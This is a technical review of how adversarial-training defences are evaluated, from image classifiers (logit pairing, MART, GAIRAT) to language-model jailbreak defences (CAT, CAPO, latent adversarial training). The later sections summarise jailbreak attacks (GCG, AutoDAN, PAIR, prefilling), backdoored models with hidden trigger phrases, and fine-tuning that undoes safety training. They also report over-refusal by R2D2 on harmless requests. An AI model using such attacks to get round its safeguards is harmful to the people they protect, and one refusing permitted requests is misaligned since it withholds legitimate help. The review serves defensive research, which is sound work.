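Researchers who propose a new training loss usually test their network with the PGD attack that earlier papers used, often 10 to 40 steps on cross-entropy, so that the results look comparable. But any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a new training loss can loosen that bound for one network while leaving it tight for another. Adversarial logit pairing, MART and geometry-aware reweighting all looked better under these tests than under stronger ones, for different reasons.

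### Adversarial logit pairing

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalises a network when an attack changes its logits. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, developed it for ImageNet, where no one had yet shown that PGD training could work. For a minibatch of $m$ clean images $x_i$ with perturbed versions $\tilde{x}_i$, the training loss is

$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|z(x_i)-z(\tilde{x}_i)\|_2^2,$$

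where $z(x)$ is the list of logits, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and $J$ is the cross-entropy on the clean and perturbed images together. Kannan and colleagues reasoned that ordinary adversarial training uses only the label the two images share, while the penalty also uses the fact that they are versions of the same picture.

Half of the training images are clean, because Kannan and colleagues got better results that way than by following the min-max formula literally. On ImageNet the attack is also targeted, meaning that it picks a wrong class $t$ and lowers $-\log p_t$, instead of raising $-\log p_y$ for the true class. They chose this because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by making the network confuse two very similar dog breeds, which is weak evidence about security. They also used targeted attacks for testing, and counted how often the network still gave the correct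 class.

With a budget of 16/255, the ALP network kept 27.9% accuracy under the worst of these attacks. A network given the same mixed training without the penalty kept 3.9%, and the best earlier defence kept 1.5%. The gains on smaller datasets were modest, from 93.2% to 96.4% on MNIST and from 44.4% to 46.9% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

The ImageNet attacks took at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 20 levels, but the box is 32 levels wide. Even if its gradient never changes sign, a pixel that starts at a random point in the box has a three in eight chance of not reaching the edge it is moving towards.

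In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested a network that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. The code ran 20 PGD steps by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then ran standard PGD for up to 1,000 steps. When the attack targeted random wrong classes, accuracy fell to 0.6% and the network predicted the target class for 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

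Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this result in private correspondence, but said that the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. The paper describes an Inception network, while the released one was a residual network. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, add that the released network was trained with a classification loss on clean images only, plus the penalty, although Kannan and colleagues mainly recommend using perturbed images as well. So the 0.6% shows that one ALP network was not robust, but it does not correct the 27.9%, which outsiders could not check without the model.

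The released network looked good in the default test because the attack ran for too few steps. Engstrom and colleagues kept the attack targeted and ran it for longer. In their plots of the loss around test images, the surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's, with a lower loss close to the image, which may explain why PGD took longer to reach an error. This is a mild form of gradient masking, in which the gradients lead to adversarial examples, but slowly.

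The choice of loss may help explain why the network was weak, but it cannot explain why a longer run of the same attack succeeded. Engstrom and colleagues point out that a targeted attack does not maximise the cross-entropy of the true class, so training on its examples no longer approximates the min-max problem. Mosbach and colleagues later confirmed that training with an untargeted attack gives higher robust accuracy.

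### Logit pairing on three datasets

Engstrom and colleagues examined one network. Mosbach and colleagues trained many, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and included logit squeezing, a cheap method from the same paper by Kannan and colleagues that penalises large logits and needs no adversarial examples. They ran PGD on each network in three ways:

- "Usual" PGD took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST, and ten steps of 2/255 on the other datasets.
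- "Longer" PGD took 200 steps of about 0.2 on MNIST, and 400 steps of 4/255 on the others.
- The last column adds restarts, 10,000 on MNIST and 100 on the others.

The budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 elsewhere, which is twice the standard one for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Training | Usual PGD | Longer PGD | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST | PGD | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
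| MNIST | PGD and ALP | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean images and ALP | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| TinyImageNet | ALP, released network | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| TinyImageNet | PGD | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| TinyImageNet | PGD and ALP | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing beat PGD training by 11 points under the usual attack but lost by 5 under the strongest one. The released ALP network for TinyImageNet went from 6.3 points ahead of PGD training to 12.7 points behind.

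All these attacks used cross-entropy, so a change of loss didn't cause the falls in accuracy. A saturated softmax is also an unlikely cause for logit squeezing, which keeps the logits small. The random start mattered a great deal. Mądry and colleagues' networks had given almost the same loss from every start, but on an MNIST network trained with a related pairing method, Mosbach and colleagues found images for which only a few of 10,000 starts led to a high loss. A better search is therefore enough to show that these networks are vulnerable, but the loss may still matter, because Mosbach and colleagues report no PGD results for a margin loss. They tried a margin loss in another attack, SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs. From a single start, SPSA left logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy on MNIST and 13.6% on CIFAR-10, so it was weaker than the longer PGD. This comparison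 doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because SPSA also searches differently.

ALP kept some of its advantage. On CIFAR-10 it was still 3.4 points ahead of the best network trained on PGD examples without it. But these figures come from 1,000 images each. On TinyImageNet the remaining lead over PGD training was 0.2 points, or two images, and clean accuracy was 4.2 points lower. On MNIST, adding the penalty to full PGD training lowered robust accuracy by 2.3 points under the strongest attack, although it had seemed to help under the usual one. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether any remaining gain is real or another effect of the distorted loss surface.

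### MART

MART, short for misclassification-aware adversarial training, grew out of an experiment that *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), a survey, describes. A network trained with ten-step PGD classified 87% of its training images correctly. Leaving the other 13% unperturbed during training made the final network far less robust, while doing the same to an equal number of correctly classified images made little difference. MART therefore gives the misclassified images extra attention. For a clean image $x$ and its perturbed version $x'$, it minimises

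$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}p_k(x')\Big) + \lambda\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

The first two terms make up the "boosted" cross-entropy, which also penalises a high probability for the strongest wrong class. The third term resembles the penalty in TRADES, but has more weight when the network assigns a low probability to the correct class of the clean image.

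Gowal and colleagues' largest network, trained with MART and extra data, had 71.08% accuracy under PGD-20 but 60.63% under their stronger suite of attacks. This 10.45-point gap is unusually large. A TRADES network of the same size, trained without extra data, lost only 1.1 points between PGD-40 and the same suite.

MART still works as a defence under the strong suite. On the smaller network that Gowal and colleagues used for most of their comparisons, it reached 51.93%, against 50.80% for plain adversarial training and 51.91% for TRADES. With extra data it reached 58.25%, close to plain training at 58.41% and behind TRADES at 59.45%. The weak test exaggerated MART's robustness and would have made it look like a clear advance.

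Gowal and colleagues blame moderate gradient masking. Their attack suite cannot confirm this, because it differs from PGD-20 in almost every respect. It takes at least 3,000 gradient steps per image instead of 20, adapts its step sizes, uses three losses and attacks each wrong class separately. Results from Robey and colleagues on small networks suggest that the extra steps alone are not the main cause. Going from 10 to 40 steps lowered the accuracy of their best MART network by 0.7 points, while attacking each wrong class separately lowered it by a further 3.6 points. But attacking each class separately lowered the accuracy of their TRADES network by almost as much, so this weakness may not be specific to MART.

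A mismatched loss could also contribute. In the earlier four-class example, the attacker could reach image A, with probabilities (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24), or image B, with (0.45, 0.55, 0, 0). Only B is an adversarial example, but A has the higher cross-entropy. Boosted cross-entropy is higher for B, at 1.60 against 1.55, because B has a strong rival class. An attack that maximises MART's own loss would therefore choose B, while one that maximises cross-entropy would choose A. Minimising the boosted loss also encourages an even spread of probability across the wrong classes, which is when cross-entropy is least informative about errors. It is an open question whether this happens often enough in a real network to matter. Attacking the 71.08% network with MART's own loss for 20 steps would have been a simple way to find out, but the strong suite did not include that loss.

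### Geometry-aware reweighting

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) starts from the idea that even a large network lacks the capacity to fit all its adversarial examples, and should concentrate on images near the decision boundary. The method, GAIRAT, estimates an image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps κ before the network makes an error. With at most $K$ steps, the image's cross-entropy gets the weight

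$$\omega = \frac{1+\tanh\big(\lambda+5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)}{2},$$

which the trainer then rescales so that the weights in a minibatch add up to 1. The weights differ enormously. If λ is 0, an image that the network misclassifies from the start has about 22,000 times the weight of one that survives every step. Training uses equal weights for an initial period, until the step counts become informative.

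The paper reports medians over five runs on CIFAR-10 with a large network. At the best checkpoint, GAIRAT had 57.81% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 51.96% for plain adversarial training. At the last checkpoint, the figures were 53.76% and 46.73%. Under a longer attack of 200 steps, 40 from each of five starts, GAIRAT led by about four points.

Two other teams re-measured GAIRAT's robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021), Hitaj, Masi and colleagues retrained the large network and multiplied its logits by ten inside the attack. In *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021), Gao, Liu and colleagues trained a smaller network and tested it with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss and AutoAttack. Two of Gao's co-authors had also worked on GAIRAT.

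| Network | Attack | Plain training | GAIRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | PGD-20, as first reported | 46.73% | 53.76% |
| Large | PGD-20, logits multiplied by 10 | 52.61% | 43.89% |
| Small | PGD | 51.16% | 56.29% |
| Small | CW | 49.74% | 45.77% |
| Small | AutoAttack | 48.57% | 32.57% |

GAIRAT leads on both networks under ordinary PGD and trails under every other attack. Gao and colleagues also tested a large network, but they report 44.63% with the same margin of error for GAIRAT under both CW and AutoAttack, so one of the two entries may be a copying mistake.

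GAIRAT changes the training loss, while PGD still attacks plain cross-entropy, but this mismatch does not explain why PGD fails. For any one image, GAIRAT's loss is cross-entropy times a positive weight. If the attacker treats that weight as fixed, it scales the whole gradient without changing any signs, so PGD takes identical steps on either loss. The PGD test of GAIRAT is therefore badly wrong even when the attack uses GAIRAT's own training loss.

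Too few steps do not explain it either. Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 fine steps of ordinary PGD barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy. Changing the loss helped the attack more than adding steps did, the reverse of what happened with logit pairing.

Hitaj and colleagues argue that larger logits restore a stronger gradient. This is doubtful, since PGD discards the size of the gradient, and Croce and Hein had to shrink a network's logits to repair vanishing gradients. Enlarging the logits more likely helps because cross-entropy then acts much like the margin loss. The result for the CW loss on the small network fits this account. GAIRAT gives very low weight to most images, so it may leave the network with little confidence and with probability spread over many wrong classes. Cross-entropy and the margin loss differ most under these conditions.

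On the small network, accuracy falls a further 13 points from CW to AutoAttack. The cause is unclear because AutoAttack adds a scale-free loss, targeted searches and a gradient-free attack all at once. The collapse is not universal. Hitaj and colleagues mention 59% accuracy under AutoAttack for the original GAIRAT network, which was trained on extra data.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fault to how GAIRAT weights training images. About four fifths of the images had a weight below 0.2, and those most vulnerable to PGD were often not those most vulnerable to CW, so GAIRAT gave little weight to many images that another attack could still exploit. Accuracy under CW fell in the same way when training used CW instead of PGD. Their alternative keeps a minimum total weight on every image and shifts weight only between its clean and perturbed versions. It reached 48.60% under AutoAttack, compared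 with 48.57% for plain training, so fixing the weakness also removed the apparent gain.

### Two meanings of fairness

A comparison of defences can be fair in the sense that every model faces the same attack, or in the sense that every model faces the strongest attack anyone can find for it. The same attack is cheap and leaves no room for favouritism. But it measures each model's true robust accuracy $r$ plus an error $g$, which is the share of images that have an adversarial example the attack fails to find. For models P and Q, the measured difference is

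$$(r_P+g_P)-(r_Q+g_Q) = (r_P-r_Q)+(g_P-g_Q).$$

Using one attack for both models does not make $g_P$ equal to $g_Q$. The following numbers are invented to show the effect.

| Attack (invented results) | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, 20 steps | 52% | 58% |
| Cross-entropy, 500 steps | 51% | 57% |
| Margin loss, 500 steps | 50% | 47% |
| Scale-free loss, 500 steps | 51% | 45% |
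| Worst result for each image | 49% | 43% |

Q leads by six points on the common 20-step test, but P leads by six when each image is scored by its worst result. The ranking changes because the 20-step test missed successful attacks on at least 3% of images for P and at least 15% for Q.

Real rankings have reversed in the same way. Croce and Hein ran Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with identical settings, against 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. The four models that ranked highest under this attack had accuracies of 89.48%, 71.40%, 69.62% and 64.42%. Their accuracies under AutoAttack were 0.00%, 36.45%, 26.93% and 36.64%, all below the 44.04% of Mądry's older network. The most robust model under AutoAttack, with 59.53%, ranked fifth under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy.

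GAIRAT's developers concede that it does not do equally well against all attacks, and argue that nobody can expect a defence trained under one specific attack to withstand every other. This would be a good reply if the other attacks used larger perturbations or a different norm. But PGD, CW and the attacks in AutoAttack all search the same box. The threat model restricts which images the attacker may submit, not how the attacker finds them, so an adversarial example from CW counts against the model as much as one from PGD. The concession therefore supports judging GAIRAT by the common test.

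The drawback of looking for each model's strongest attack is that the result depends on how hard the evaluator tries. Suppose Q's designers ran every attack in the invented table on P, but only the two cross-entropy attacks on their own model. They could truthfully report upper bounds of 49% for P and 57% for Q. This can happen unintentionally, since researchers naturally work harder to break a rival's defence than their own.

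The two aims are compatible if the common test is a pool of attacks that anyone may add to, with every attack run on every model. Running an attack designed for one model on all the others takes some extra computing time, but it prevents uneven effort from deciding the ranking. The results for GAIRAT show why the pool must also include the original attack. Multiplying the logits by ten lowered GAIRAT's accuracy but raised that of the plainly trained network from 46.73% to 52.61%. Replacing ordinary PGD with this new attack would have put plain training 8.7 points ahead of GAIRAT. The lead is 2.8 points when each network is scored on whichever attack lowers its accuracy more.

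### A protocol for comparing defences

The failures above suggest the following procedure.

```
for each model: choose a checkpoint on held-out images
steps = 50
repeat:
    for each model:
        for each attack in the pool:
            attack every test image, using this many steps
        score = share of images right under every attack so far
    steps = 2 * steps
until no model's score has fallen by more than 0.2 points
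```

The pool needs at least three kinds of loss. The first is the model's own training loss, because the trainer claims to have made it small and because it can rank perturbed images differently from cross-entropy, as it can for MART. For an ALP network, this loss includes the distance between the clean and perturbed logits, which has a zero gradient at the clean image, so the attack must start elsewhere. For GAIRAT, attacking the training loss is the same as ordinary PGD, so the training loss alone is not enough. The second is a margin loss, with a separate search for each wrong class or for the few most likely ones, which covers cases where cross-entropy rises without producing an error. The third is a scale-free loss such as DLR, which covers networks with unusually large or small logits. An attacker can also run cross-entropy at several scales, as Hitaj and colleagues did with factors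 from 0.01 to 100.

An image counts as robust for a model only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the pool, so the combined figures in the invented table are lower than those for the strongest single attack.

Doubling the number of steps until accuracy settles would have exposed the released ALP network, whose accuracy was still falling well beyond 20 steps, but not GAIRAT, whose accuracy under ordinary PGD had settled at too high a value. Croce and Hein also warn that the number of steps is a misleading guide to an attack's strength. The evaluator therefore has to vary the number of restarts too, and either vary the step size or use Auto-PGD. On the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, a longer attack with larger steps left 39.0% accuracy, which would have looked like real robustness to anyone who stopped before trying restarts.

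If one model needs more steps before its score settles, all the models should get them. The fairest measure of attack effort is the number of gradients per image, since a time limit would favour slow networks. One run of 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes takes 900 gradients, so untargeted cross-entropy should get nine starts of 100 steps in a comparison. Running 200 steps from each of 10,000 starts takes two million gradients per image, which explains why Mosbach and colleagues used a sample of 1,000 images. Training conditions should match as well. The MART network with 71.08% accuracy had 267 million weights and extra data, so we can learn little about MART from its score unless other methods get the same advantages.

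The choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the method. In the GAIRAT paper's own PGD-20 results, GAIRAT leads plain training by 5.9 points when both use their best checkpoint and by 7.0 when both use their last. Comparing GAIRAT's best with plain training's last would have given a lead of 11.1. Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the test images also inflates the final result, because one of many checkpoints will do well against that attack on those images by luck. Gowal and colleagues avoided this by choosing checkpoints on held-out images and saving their strong attack suite for the final evaluation. They recommend strong attacks for choosing checkpoints too, because a weak attack may favour whichever checkpoint masks its gradients most. The selection attack should therefore use at least two losses, even if it takes few steps.

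Finally, researchers must report enough detail for others to repeat their results: the budget, the norm, the loss, the number and size of the steps, the restarts, the number of test images, the rule for choosing checkpoints and the variation between training runs. They should also state whether an attack was targeted, because a network that is hard to push toward one random class out of 1,000 may still be easy to push into some other error. The ALP episode shows that releasing the code is not enough if the model behind the headline figure stays private.

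### How existing rules compare

Carlini and colleagues covered most of this in their 2019 guidelines. They ask researchers to state a precise threat model, adapt attacks to the defence, show that the attacks have converged, list all settings, release models and code, and report the worst result for each example over all attacks. The protocol above is more specific about which losses to try, and adds equal budgets across models and a rule for choosing checkpoints. Croce and Hein found that evaluations could be poor even when researchers tried to follow the guidelines. They attribute this to the need to tune attacks for each defence, and offer AutoAttack as a test that needs no tuning.

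The guidelines also recommend simple checks for masking, such as confirming that an iterative attack beats a one-step attack. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) reports that some leading defences may suffer from gradient masking even though they generally pass such checks. Passing all of them is therefore only weak evidence that a result is sound, though failing one is a good reason to distrust it.

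RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. AutoAttack runs the same pool of attacks with the same settings on every model and takes the worst result for each image. The pool includes attacks that use cross-entropy and a scale-free loss aimed at separate wrong classes, but none based on the individual model's training loss. The number of steps is also fixed, whether or not the score has settled. To make up for such gaps, and to stop trainers from tuning their defences to AutoAttack, RobustBench also accepts outside results from adaptive attacks, and counts the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has demonstrated for each model. Popular models are likely to attract more of this outside scrutiny than obscure ones.

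RobustBench also accepts only models whose gradients with respect to the input are not zero, whose answers do not involve randomness, and which do not solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. It excludes other defences on the grounds that they often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, except where a proof backs them up. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), which ranks defences against several kinds of perturbation at once, adopts the same conditions. These conditions would not have excluded ALP, MART or GAIRAT, which are ordinary networks with altered training losses, so a fair evaluation of such defences depends on the attacks used.

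Even a varied pool of attacks can fail. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) put a small, fully differentiable network in front of an ordinary classifier. The combination resisted standard PGD and all the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, including FAB, apparently through gradient masking. Attacks that don't use gradients, such as Square Attack, could still work on a single such model. Choosing at random among several such models defeated those attacks too, and AutoAttack's version for randomised models contains only gradient attacks. RobustBench's ban on randomness would exclude such an ensemble, but testing one elsewhere requires an attack designed for it.

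## Attack loss and training loss in language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get an answer anyway. Researchers have also tried adversarial training as a defence against jailbreaks, but unlike in image classification, a prompt has no pixel values to adjust slightly, and there is no label to mark a reply as right or wrong.

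A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD has to move its input a short way along the gradient, but a small step from "cat" towards "dog" does not land on another token. Trying every string is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^90 different strings of 20 tokens.

R2D2, an early method by Mazeika and colleagues, trained on adversarial token strings. It found them with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search that runs the model on many candidate strings, so updating one adversarial prompt took 2,570 forward and backward passes. Later methods instead attack the continuous vectors that represent the tokens inside the model.

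### Continuous adversarial training

The first layer of a language model replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) run PGD on these embeddings in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*. The attack adds a separate vector of Euclidean length at most ε to each token's embedding. The resulting embeddings usually don't correspond to any real text, but the model can still process them.

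Let $x$ be a harmful request, $y$ a refusal and $\hat y$ a harmful reply written in advance. The inner maximisation makes the harmful reply as likely as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \log P(\hat y \mid x+\delta).$$

Their main method, CAT, then updates the weights to make the refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely under the same perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\; -\log P(y \mid x+\delta) + \log P(\hat y \mid x+\delta).$$

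A model could satisfy this by refusing everything, so CAT adds an ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which make up seven eighths of the data. One training step looks like this:

```
for each harmful request x in the minibatch:
    repeat 10 times:
        g     = gradient of log P(harmful reply | x + delta) in delta
        delta = project(delta + alpha * sign(g))
loss = - 0.5 * log P(refusal | x + delta)
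       + 0.5 * log P(harmful reply | x + delta)
       - 1.0 * log P(normal reply | harmless prompt)
update the weights to lower the average loss
```

Cut-offs keep the first two terms from dominating once those terms are low enough. A weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 for R2D2, although R2D2's minibatches were four times as large.

A second method, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations. Let $h$ be the log-odds of the refusal over the harmful reply under attack, minus the original model's log-odds without an attack. CAPO minimises $(h-\tfrac{1}{2\beta})^2$. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at $h = 2$, where the odds of a refusal under attack are about 7.4 times the original model's odds without an attack. Keeping $h$ near a fixed value stops the model from drifting too far from the original.

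Xhonneux and colleagues tested the models on 40 harmful requests. GCG appends a string of tokens to the request, while AutoDAN and PAIR produce more varied prompts. The middle columns show how often each attack succeeded, so lower is better.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25.0% | 12.5% | 40.0% | 97.5% |
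| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5.0% | 2.5% | 40.0% | 65.0% |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 65.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75.0% | 60.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5.0% | 0% | 10.0% | 99.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60.0% | 42.5% |

The last column matters because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the other three. R2D2 answered only 17 of 40 harmless requests, which included a request for a story. Some entries are uncertain. The paper's text gives 40% instead of 60% for PAIR against R2D2, and its table labels the trained Zephyr model CAPO, but the text and training settings indicate CAT.

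The perturbations themselves seem to matter. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained a Gemma model with CAPO's loss but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for the full method. Training with a one-step attack lowered the success rate by 62.5 points, with no sign of catastrophic overfitting, but they tested this version only against GCG.

### Latent adversarial training

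Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's internal activations instead of its embeddings. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) attack the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They hypothesise that activations represent more abstract features than the input does, so perturbing them during training may remove the source of a behaviour more thoroughly.

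Their attack takes the loss used for the defence and swaps the labels of the two replies:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{attack:}\quad &\min_{\delta}\; -\log P(\hat y\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P(y\mid x,\delta)\big)\\
\text{defence:}\quad &\min_{\theta}\; -\log P(y\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P(\hat y\mid x,\delta)\big)
\end{aligned}$$

In each training step, PGD adjusts perturbations at four layers together, each with its own Euclidean budget. It perturbs only the prompt positions, because the attack and the defence use different replies. The trainer then updates the weights to minimise the defence loss plus a term that preserves the model's behaviour on harmless conversations without an attack.

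On Llama 3 8B, ordinary refusal training reduced GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 3.9%, and adding embedding and latent attacks reduced it to 0.9%. PAIR's success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3% with refusal training alone, but fell to 3.3% with the attacks added. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues did not train a Llama 3 model with embedding attacks alone, so these results don't isolate the contribution of the latent attacks.

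### Do these attacks maximise the training loss?

If the model could give only two replies, the refusal and the prepared harmful one, making one more likely would make the other less likely. Both attacks would then maximise the loss that CAT or LAT minimises. As with image classifiers that have more than two classes, the match breaks down because other replies are possible. Suppose an attack can reach either of two perturbations, with these invented probabilities:

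| | Refusal | Harmful reply | Anything else | CAT's loss | LAT's defence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.12 |
| Perturbation B | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 2.30 | 4.71 |

Both training losses are higher at B, where the model almost never refuses, but both attacks select A, where the harmful reply is more likely. Swapping the labels therefore gives a closely related but different loss.

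With CAPO, the attack can even lower the training loss. If $h$ is 4 before the attack, the loss is $(4-2)^2 = 4$. An attack that makes the harmful reply more likely and lowers $h$ to 2 reduces the loss to zero.

The mismatch may be an advantage, since nonsense output at B is harmless. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a model against an untargeted attack, which only makes the refusal less likely and so maximises one of the two terms in the defence loss. Under most jailbreaks, this model was about as robust as the one trained against the targeted attack, or slightly less so, but it was much less robust under GCG and under prefilling, an attack that supplies the beginning of the model's reply. Xhonneux and colleagues left a similar comparison for future work. Neither team tested an attack that maximises the whole training loss, so these results support aiming at a harmful reply but don't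 settle whether the losses should match.

### A likely target reply and a harmful reply

A harmful reply can take countless forms, but the attacks measure the likelihood of one fixed wording. This likelihood is a looser surrogate loss than cross-entropy is for an image classifier. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a 20-token reply in which each token has a probability of one half has a probability of about one in a million. The model may still be very likely to give the same information in other words. Conversely, an attack can make the opening of the target reply likely without producing anything useful after it.

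Low likelihood for the target doesn't show that the model is safe. High likelihood for the refusal at every allowed perturbation would be better evidence, just as low worst-case cross-entropy is for an image classifier. But CAT's attack doesn't search for the perturbation where the refusal is least likely, so a model that withstands it may still give the refusal low likelihood at another allowed perturbation.

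Researchers usually have another language model judge whether the replies are harmful, and these judges disagree. Sheshadri and colleagues scored attacks on the original Llama 3 8B with two of them:

| Attack | Success according to StrongReject | Success according to HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 54.0% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 72.9% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 59.6% |

Even StrongReject may count too many successes. After checking replies by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that, in some cases, most of its reported successes may be false. Xhonneux and colleagues found the opposite error in the HarmBench judge, which had labelled harmful answers safe. The comparisons between training methods came out much the same under both judges, so they are more trustworthy than the success rates.

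### Training perturbations and real prompts

Attacks on image classifiers normally search the same box in training and testing, but CAT and jailbreaks search different sets. CAT moves the embeddings of the existing tokens a short distance, while a jailbreak can add tokens or rewrite the whole request.

For the three largest models, ε was between 5% and 7.5% of the average embedding's length. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 1.41 times that length apart, or about 19 to 28 times ε. If most pairs of tokens are even roughly that far apart, CAT's perturbations never turn one token into another. In that case, even a proof that no perturbation within ε succeeds would not apply to a reworded prompt.

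Whether robustness carries over therefore has to be tested, and the results vary. CAT cut GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B by 70 percentage points but PAIR's by only 12.5, and on Phi-3-Mini it didn't lower PAIR's success rate. The CAPO version of Phi-3-Mini withstood GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR completely, but an attack that fills the prompt with examples still succeeded 17.5% of the time. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that R2D2's refusals, and to some extent those of their own models, depended on the grammar of a request. The training requests had all followed a similar pattern.

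They report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the continuous attack can stand in for GCG, which takes more compute. The evidence is weak. The models were all variants of Gemma, and the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation of that size would give with only four models. Both losses also measure the likelihood of a prepared reply, so a strong correlation between them is weak evidence about harmfulness.

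Some evidence from LAT is more encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that other researchers had given a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes the model comply with harmful requests. They trained the models without knowing the phrase, so it never appeared in the training data. In one model, the average safety score when the phrase was present rose from −12.9 to −8.7 after ordinary preference training, and to 2.7 when latent attacks were added.

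Attackers who have a model's weights remain a threat. They can ignore the limit on the size of the perturbation, and when Xhonneux and colleagues removed that limit, the continuous attack made the target replies likely on all their models. This result suggests that gradient masking was not blocking the attack. Attackers with the weights can also retrain the model. Sheshadri and colleagues used several methods to make models forget hazardous knowledge, then briefly fine-tuned the models. On average, this fine-tuning restored 74.7% of the lost performance without LAT and 59.9% with it.

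All these models had fewer than ten billion parameters. Later work has tried to narrow the gap between embeddings and real text, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes several attempts. MixAT (2025) adds some token-level attacks to continuous training, with a similar running time. Theory and experiments by Fu and colleagues (2025) suggest that training on adversarial suffixes of one length protects against suffixes of quadratically greater length, though this protection may not extend to rewritten prompts. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses why perturbing embeddings helps against token-level jailbreaks, and uses the analysis to design an extra penalty for the training loss.

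The same question arises for models that score text, such as search rankers and the reward models used to train chatbots. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests whether these models are also robust to attacks not used in training. It notes that Adv-RM's developers had not tested their earlier method for reward models against standard attacks.

### Persistent PGD in parameter decomposition

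PGD also has a use in language models that involves no harmful text, and in this case the attack loss and the training loss are the same function. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) try to explain a small language model by splitting its weight matrices into 38,912 simple pieces. About 10,000 of these end up being used, and on average only 205 matter at any one position in a text.

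A second network gives each piece an importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each position. If $g$ is 0, removing some or all of that piece should not change the model's output, whatever else happens to the other unimportant pieces. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues multiply each piece by

$$m = g+(1-g)\,r, \qquad 0\le r\le 1.$$

A piece with $g = 1$ is essential and always keeps its full strength, while $r$ can set the strength of a piece with $g = 0$ anywhere from 0 to 1. PGD searches for the values of $r$ that maximise the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and altered models. Training then changes the pieces and their importances to lower the same divergence.

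A thorough new search for $r$ values at each of the 400,000 training steps would have taken a lot of compute, so Bushnaq and colleagues keep one set throughout training and update it three times per step. As in free adversarial training, the values carry over from one minibatch to the next. With a learning rate of 0.01, each value moves by only about 0.03 per training step.

This shortcut could fail if training changes the pieces so that the persistent search gets stuck at a local maximum. The measured divergence would then stay low even though other values of $r$ are much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues raise this as a hypothetical risk and don't report seeing it. To guard against it, they start a new search on every batch during evaluation and run it for more steps.

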